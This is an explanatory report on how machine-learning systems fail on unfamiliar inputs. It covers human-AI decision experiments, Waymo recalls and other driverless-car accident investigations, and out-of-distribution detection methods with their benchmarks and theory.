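On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases, no group did significantly better than the model, and on biographies every group did significantly worse. The gap between people and the model was usually smaller on unfamiliar cases, but in the release task it shrank because the model's accuracy fell by 13 points and unaided people's fell by 5.

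People and the model had room to do better together. On unfamiliar release cases, each was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 20% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right about 80% of the time. In practice, the groups' accuracy stayed close to the model's.

In the release task, people followed the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Participants who never saw the predictions also gave the same wrong answers less often on unfamiliar cases, so the difference could arise even if no one noticed anything about the model's reliability. In the biography task, participants followed the model's wrong predictions about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

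The shift in this experiment was mild compared with a new kind of vehicle or a camera fault, since a 24-year-old defendant is not very different from a 25-year-old. The researchers also chose the divisions that produced a large drop in the model's accuracy. The participants were not judges, who might notice different things.

### Explanations that people can explore

Some groups could explore the model interactively by changing a defendant's age or number of arrests, or deleting words from a biography, and seeing how the prediction changed. Liu and colleagues expected this to help people criticise wrong predictions, but it did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with fixed explanations.

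Participants nevertheless found the interactive version more useful in both defendant tasks. When asked what had influenced their decisions, those who had explored the model named age and offence type more often in one task, and race and sex more often in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring the model may have reinforced existing biases.

A person's opinion of a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps. Morey and colleagues point to a similar mismatch in a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

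Practice on selected examples did not solve the problem either. In the two defendant tasks, no group was significantly more accurate than any other, with or without practice. The practice used only five or six examples, so longer training might work better. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose choosing examples to teach people when to rely on a model. Such training might teach a driver to distrust the lane keeper in tunnels if engineers already know that it fails there, but it cannot include kinds of failure that nobody has found.

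### Predicting what a model will do

Even a model that uses only seven facts about each defendant can surprise its users. In trial sessions that Liu and colleagues ran with 15 people, one participant saw that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the release terms. The participant expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully, but participants found this hard to work out. NVIDIA's lane keeper, by comparison, has about 250,000 weights.

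People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple formula with few inputs were better than others at predicting the model's estimates, but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers thought the extra information might have distracted them from the apartments' unusual features. A reminder to look closely at the case itself may therefore help a supervisor more than learning how the model normally works.

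### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether explanations would reveal them. For example, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of the youngest patients, so a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. For a sound model, the figure was below 10%.

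In a separate test, 200 people rated whether they would recommend models that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find them. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
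|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, pixel highlights and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral and would not reliably stop a hospital from adopting the model.

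TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so it can't test for a shortcut nobody has thought to name. Pixel highlights can reveal a hospital tag only if the user looks at an image that contains one. The highlights also often fell on the tag when the model wasn't using it, which could lead engineers to reject a sound model. Both methods had trouble detecting a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the shortcut.

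*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It measures whether explanations of models with a shortcut differ from explanations of models without it. A difference can show that an explanation contains useful information, but someone supervising a single model in use has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, so they may not recognise that information.

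### Written explanations and automated supervisors

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether technical explanations that a language model had turned into fluent text helped a judge decide when to rely on another model's predictions. The judges were language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to people.

| Judge | Unfamiliar cases, no written explanation | Unfamiliar cases, written explanation |
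|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% correct | 29% correct |
| GPT-4o | 5% correct | 1% correct |
| Both together | 30% correct | 15% correct |

On familiar cases, the judges were right 95% of the time without an explanation and 98% with one, so a test on those cases alone would have suggested that explanations helped slightly. Without an explanation, the judges' average confidence was only about 4% lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so it would have given little warning. Both judges are old by 2026 standards, and newer models might do better. But the two judges' accuracy differed so much that anyone replacing a human supervisor with a language model would need to test that particular model on unfamiliar cases.

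### Where people do better than the model

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, unaided people scored higher than the model only on the release task with young defendants. The difference was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is weak support for keeping people involved, though predicting a stranger's future is difficult for anyone.

Liu and colleagues distinguish such predictions from tasks where people's own judgement defines the right answer, such as identifying what a photograph shows. People have a clearer advantage on the second kind of task. In the speech tests that Lohn reports, for example, people made a little more than half as many mistakes as Deep Speech 2 when there was real background noise. People can also recognise a fallen tree or a person on an electric scooter without special training, even if the model's data contained neither.

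There is some evidence that people and models can do better together than either does alone when they are about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which this happened with product reviews and law school admission questions, though the inputs were not unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues did not get the same result for predictions about defendants, even when people and the model were close in accuracy. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough, because people also have to know when to overrule the model.

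A driver has less time to decide than the participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They had no time limit and typically took about nine minutes in total, or roughly 20 seconds per case including practice. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in 20 seconds. The participants also knew that each case required a decision, whereas a driver has to notice that something is wrong after hours without a problem. Remote supervisors may face many such decisions at once, as Waymo's staff did during a power cut in San Francisco.

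## Driverless vehicles on public roads: fleet records and accident investigations

A robotaxi has no driver to notice a flooded road and brake, so its software must handle the flood or request help from a remote worker. Waymo is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts its fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. The company reports far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, but its cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.

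### Crashes per mile

Waymo claims its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its earlier figures were 91% and 80%, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in 2025 that the fleet had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, the total would have doubled by about July 2026, and the fleet grew in the meantime.

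Waymo's own researchers compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divide the number of crashes by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel, and compare the result with police-reported crashes per mile in the same cities. They count crashes regardless of who caused them.

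The recorded crash rate for human drivers needs to be corrected because police never learn of many minor crashes. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true human rate about 1.47 times the recorded one. If the 82% figure includes this correction, it would be about 74% without it. The correction matters less for serious crashes, since police record nearly all of them.

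Insurance claims offer a partly independent check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline drawn from the insurer Swiss Re's data. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims, against about 78 expected for human drivers, and 2 injury claims, against about 26. Two injury claims is a small number, but even seven would have been 73% fewer than expected. Although the baseline came from the insurer, Waymo staff helped write the study.

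Newspapers can also work from the crash reports that companies have to file. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis, which shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because it put more cars on the road, so raw counts can mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California that year, or 94%. A company with an average crash rate would have the same share if it drove 94% of the miles.

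Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets, where the cars have done most of their driving. They are weaker evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers only in November 2025. Crash rates also leave out dangerous events that end without a crash, such as the eleven times Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026.

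### What a recall report contains

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a report with NHTSA. Waymo's recalls seldom send cars back to a workshop, because the company owns them all and can change their software or restrict where they drive. The number of vehicles in a report includes every vehicle that ran the affected system, whether or not it failed.

| Report filed | Situation | Vehicles | First change |
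|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Smaller operating domain |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Smaller operating domain |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | New software |

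NHTSA publishes these reports, but Waymo writes them, so the explanations are the company's own. The reports describe the automated driving system as one component and do not separate its learned parts from its hand-written rules.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car crossed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down its left side past the stop arm.

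NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

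The feature had existed before the update without causing this behaviour, so a shortage of school buses in the original training data cannot by itself explain why the failures began when they did. The new prediction method may have had too few examples of stopped buses, but the report does not cover this. The report shows that changing one part of a system can cause a failure in a situation that the whole system used to handle. Testing the average accuracy of the new predictions could easily miss such a failure.

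Waymo sent corrected software to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then, the cars had received 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and had caused no collisions. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when students were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the district then told NHTSA about five more violations in November that followed Waymo's software updates. Waymo believed its cars were by then better than human drivers in these situations.

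A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board, began an investigation in January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software.

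This shows that the violations continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas the query opened almost a year after the repair. If, for example, there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 40 weeks of school, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by 72%. The later violations could also have a different cause from the one Waymo removed.

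### The power cut in San Francisco

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises *Fast Company*'s later examination of hundreds of pages of city records. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and stayed where they were.

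A driverless car can request help from a remote worker when its software has low confidence in what to do, but that day the requests came faster than the staff could answer. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls.

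Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could handle them. The weak point was a fallback that relied on cars needing help at different times. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every ten hours, they make 100 requests an hour, which keeps three or four people busy. If a power cut makes every car request help once every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 200 people. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this surge in requests.

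According to GSMinfo, San Francisco officials now consider robotaxis good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and they use digital boundaries to keep the cars away from large events.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its perception had therefore worked at least in part. The software had enough information to stop the car but only slowed it, which would have been appropriate for a large puddle.

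One possible reason is that the right action depends on the water's depth, but cameras and laser sensors mostly measure its surface, so shallow and deep water can look alike. Training data full of cars driving safely through puddles would then make the system more likely to slow down and continue. Waymo has not said whether this happened, and a badly chosen rule for possible floods would have produced the same behaviour.

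As a first remedy, on the day of the event, Waymo used weather information and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction takes effect immediately and does not require anyone to understand the fault, but it depends on predicting where flooding will occur. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

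NHTSA accepted the restriction only as an interim measure. In its reply to the recall report, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove past signs closing the ramps and entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about planned closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and police lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

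NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, gives two possible causes, one or both of which may apply: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either cause could produce the same path, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software chooses the option with the lower expected penalty, and the penalty is 10 for staying behind a hazard and 30 for entering a closed lane. If the software estimates a 90% chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 27, so the car stays where it is. If poor recognition lowers that estimate to 30%, the expected penalty is 9 and the car enters the lane. The car would also enter with the estimate at 90% if engineers had set the penalty for a closed lane at only 10, because the expected penalty would again be 9.

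More pictures of construction zones could correct the first fault but not necessarily the second. Any software that searches for a path without obstacles also tends to favor a closed lane, because the cones have kept other traffic out of it.

Waymo's update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. According to the amended NHTSA report, the update began on 16 June, Waymo first returned to freeways on 25 June, and all the cars were updated by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

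In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counted construction zones as the third problem on which a quick fix by the company had failed. Waymo's restrictions after the April events had not prevented the ones in May. His criticism gained support in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

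Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo narrowed the operating domain again on 6 November, after a software update and a first, smaller restriction had not been enough. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and the company added further limits over the next two days.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The order remains in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other cities, and filed a new recall on 19 November. At the end of that month, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

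The June update may have helped despite the new incidents. Waymo had extended its freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September, so its cars were probably encountering more closures. Nobody outside the company can calculate how often a car that encounters a closed lane enters it, because the reports cover only failures.

### Police who direct traffic

The state's order also cited an event on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. He did not know the practice when he first encountered it as a driver, but he inferred from his general knowledge of police that he should stay behind them.

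The second recall of 19 November concerns a collision on 8 May 2026, a date that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* takes from the federal documents. An officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled the Waymo car to stop. The car recognised the signal and stopped at the line, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden from view, according to Tiền Phong.

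The software recognised the officer's gesture correctly but did not keep obeying it. The correct action depended on what the car had seen a few seconds earlier. Every image in the sequence could have been familiar, since junctions with no visible officer are very common in city driving, in which case a monitor that flags unusual images would have missed the error. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November. There has been little time since then to see whether it works.

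Hogan expects robotaxis to learn such social situations one recall at a time, as people learn them from experience. Koopman objects that the same problems keep returning after repairs. The school bus and closed lane cases support Koopman so far, but two cases are too few to predict how future repairs will turn out.

### Were the situations missing from the training data?

None of these cases proves that the training data lacked the situation. Waymo has not published the contents of its training data, and the recall reports describe only the vehicles' behaviour. To find out, Waymo's engineers would need to search the data for similar scenes, or retrain the system with and without them, as the cyclone researchers did with storms.

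Some of the evidence suggests that gaps in the training data did not cause these failures. In February 2026, two months before the flood event, Waymo showed a generated scene of a flooded street to demonstrate its world model. Its engineers had thought of floods, though such scenes may not have reached the software in the cars. The cars also had a rule for dark traffic lights and a feature for school buses. The traffic break is the most likely case of a real gap, because the practice is unusual and the car seems to have treated the police as slow traffic to overtake. Even there, a wrong priority would explain the car's behaviour as well as a missing example would.

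### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Investigators can tell such explanations apart when they have the car's internal records. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

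| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, with room to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision likely |
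| 0.2 | Bicycle | Begin slowing and sound an alarm |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 110 metres away, and the software never completely lost track of her. But each time its classification of her changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along a lane.

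The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. This is the clearest gap in any of the road cases. The Board found it in the assumptions engineers had built into the system and did not have to infer it from a shortage of training images.

The software also waited one second after it detected the danger, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. If it had braked at once at 7 m/s², it would still have hit her, but at about 17 mph instead of 39. If it had started braking equally hard 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in time.

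Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. She had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up too late. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. The unfamiliar input therefore led to the crash only because the other protections also failed.

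### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's 2024 report included an analysis of the car's data by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, so the car carried out a manoeuvre that its designers had intended as the safe response. One of its cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify or track her.

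The robotaxi chose its response from a list of crash types, but it misclassified the crash, and its fallback response caused further injury. A human driver who had just driven over someone would know that something was under the car, even without having practised for it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. In its recall report, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to 1 October would have been weak evidence that the software was free of this fault.

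The case also shows how much regulators depend on companies for crash data. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Among other grounds, it alleged that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV and Cruise disagreed over whether Cruise had disclosed the dragging at their first meeting about the crash.

### Tesla in poor visibility

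Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes by itself but requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA opened an investigation of the system in October 2024 after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

In March 2026, NHTSA raised its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This more detailed stage can lead to a recall, but it does not mean the agency has found a defect. The agency is examining whether the software detects when its cameras no longer provide a clear enough view and warns the driver in time to act.

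Glare and fog are common, so a large fleet must have recorded many hours of both. More examples could teach the system to notice that its view is poor and to slow down or hand over control, but only a different sensor could detect a car that fog has hidden from the camera. Crashes in glare and fog therefore reflect the limits of both the sensors and the learned system, and the crash reports alone do not show how much each contributed.

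### From incidents to rates

A low crash rate can hide repeated failures in unusual situations, much as average scores hid the weakness of the cyclone models. Suppose construction zones make up 0.1% of a fleet's miles and its cars have 50 times their usual injury rate there. That extra danger to passengers and road workers would raise the fleet's overall injury rate by only about 5%. A fleet that would otherwise have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would still have about 81% fewer.

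Investigators with full logs can establish that a failure is possible and often how it happened, but not how common it is. The cases that become public are not a random sample, because police, passengers and bystanders notice a robotaxi in a construction zone, but no one reports a car that takes a poor path through an empty junction at night.

It is also hard to know what a human driver would have done in the same situation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the collision is evidence of good driving, but the estimate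 comes from a simulation by the company under investigation.

Calculating rates for these incidents would require counting how many closed lanes, stopped buses and flooded roads the cars met, as well as how many they mishandled. Waymo could then show whether its cars enter a smaller share of closed lanes after a software update, and regulators could compare that share with the share human drivers enter on the same freeways.

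## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a safe action

Engineers who cannot collect training data for every condition can still try to detect unfamiliar ones during use. A run-time monitor checks a learned controller's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm when it detects such a condition. A fallback is a simpler action or controller that takes over when the learned controller is not trustworthy. In their review of detection methods, Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the learned model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter needs less computation than a wrapper, but its quality depends on the model it checks.

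### Scoring an input

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest number is the model's confidence. If a network gives scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ to $K$ classes, its confidence is

$$\max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

and low confidence triggers the alarm. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores of this type in which none was best on every dataset, although plain confidence did best overall. But confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images, as Hein and colleagues found. One alternative, the energy score, uses only the denominator. Class scores of (10, 5, 5) and (1, −4, −4) both give a confidence of 98.7%, but the logarithms of their denominators are about 10 and 1, so the energy score distinguishes them. It can still fail far from the data, where a network's scores may keep growing.

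A second family measures distance from the training examples. Engineers run every training example through the network and store its features, the numbers that a late layer produces. For a new input $x$ with features $\phi(x)$, the monitor finds the $k$-th nearest stored example $x_{(k)}$ and computes

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Using, say, the tenth nearest example instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The method works only if inputs with different meanings have different features. Hodge and colleagues warn that a new kind of object may share its texture or shape with a familiar one, so its features may lie close to the stored ones.

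Disagreement among several models is another signal. Engineers train copies from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, used five networks that predict a robot's next position. If $\sigma_{i,j}$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions for coordinate $j$ at step $i$, and there are $d$ coordinates, the score for a planned movement is

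$$u = \max_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_{i,j}^2}$$

When five copies of a model predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 for a single coordinate, the standard deviation is 0.07, compared with 1.6 for predictions of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0. The copies can agree and all be wrong, much as the AI weather models tended to miss the same record events. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time.

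The last family uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an input to a few numbers, $h(x)$, while the other tries to restore the original from them. After training on familiar inputs only, it should restore unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor computes

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{d}\lVert x - g(h(x)) \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the restoring network and $d$ is now the number of pixels. This needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. It is less accurate near the edge of the training data, and some engineers therefore combine it with a distance in the compressed space.

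### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. Engineers compute the scores of $n$ familiar examples that the model did not train on and sort them from lowest to highest. To accept at least a share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs, they use the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.95$, that is the 950th score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 95% of the time.

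The argument holds for any score and any model, but it requires the new input and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. A controller that reaches new states breaks this condition. The guarantee also covers only familiar inputs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### Benchmark results

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, which *OpenOOD* (2022) describes as the probability that a familiar example gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and separates "near" unfamiliar images, such as other kinds of object, from "far" ones, such as textures or handwritten digits. *GROOD* (2023) lists the image sets in each group.

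*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports recent results for a detector that uses CLIP, a model that links images with text.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects of other kinds (NINCO, near) | 84% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 97% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100, near) | 92% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Handwritten digits (far) | 100% |

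The detector separates digits from photographs of objects perfectly, but few controllers will face inputs that differ so clearly. On NINCO, a threshold that correctly classifies about 95% of one group of images misclassifies about 61% of the other. Even the good results may overstate the detector's ability, because CLIP was trained on a very large collection of web images that probably included many of the "unfamiliar" kinds of object.

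A detector can score well on ordinary tests by reacting to any change in the pictures. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore adds a harder test in which familiar objects still count as familiar when conditions change. A car's monitor needs this ability because it would be useless if it raised an alarm at every change of light.

Curation of training data affects the monitor as well as the controller. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 detection algorithms in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. Many of the algorithms could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong.

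### What a detector has to assume

A detector learns from familiar examples and must then recognise inputs it has no examples of. Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of their 2022 paper, that no algorithm can learn to do this for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. "Learn" here means that the detector's error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve as the number of familiar examples grows.

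One obstacle is that different causes can produce the same input. Thick fog and a failing camera, for example, might produce the same grey image. Whether the monitor should accept that image depends on how often each cause produces it, and the training data contain no information about the failing camera.

The problem can persist even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for this to help.

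Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it is enough to assume every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. This is close to the nearest-neighbour method above, which may explain why that method does well on textures and digits.

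However, filling in the region can take an impractical number of examples. Suppose each feature varies independently over a range ten times as wide as the gap. Each example covers only the inputs within $\tau$ of it, so covering the whole region takes at least 32 examples with two features and more than $10^{21}$ with twenty. Real images may occupy only a small part of that space, but nobody can determine the size of the gap from the training data either. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design detectors for particular settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

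### Mostly false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones will produce about 500 false alarms for each unfamiliar input.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

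Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are right. At ten images a second, the driver would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. People corrected a model better when accurate warnings marked the cases unfamiliar to it, but a driver would soon learn to ignore this alarm.

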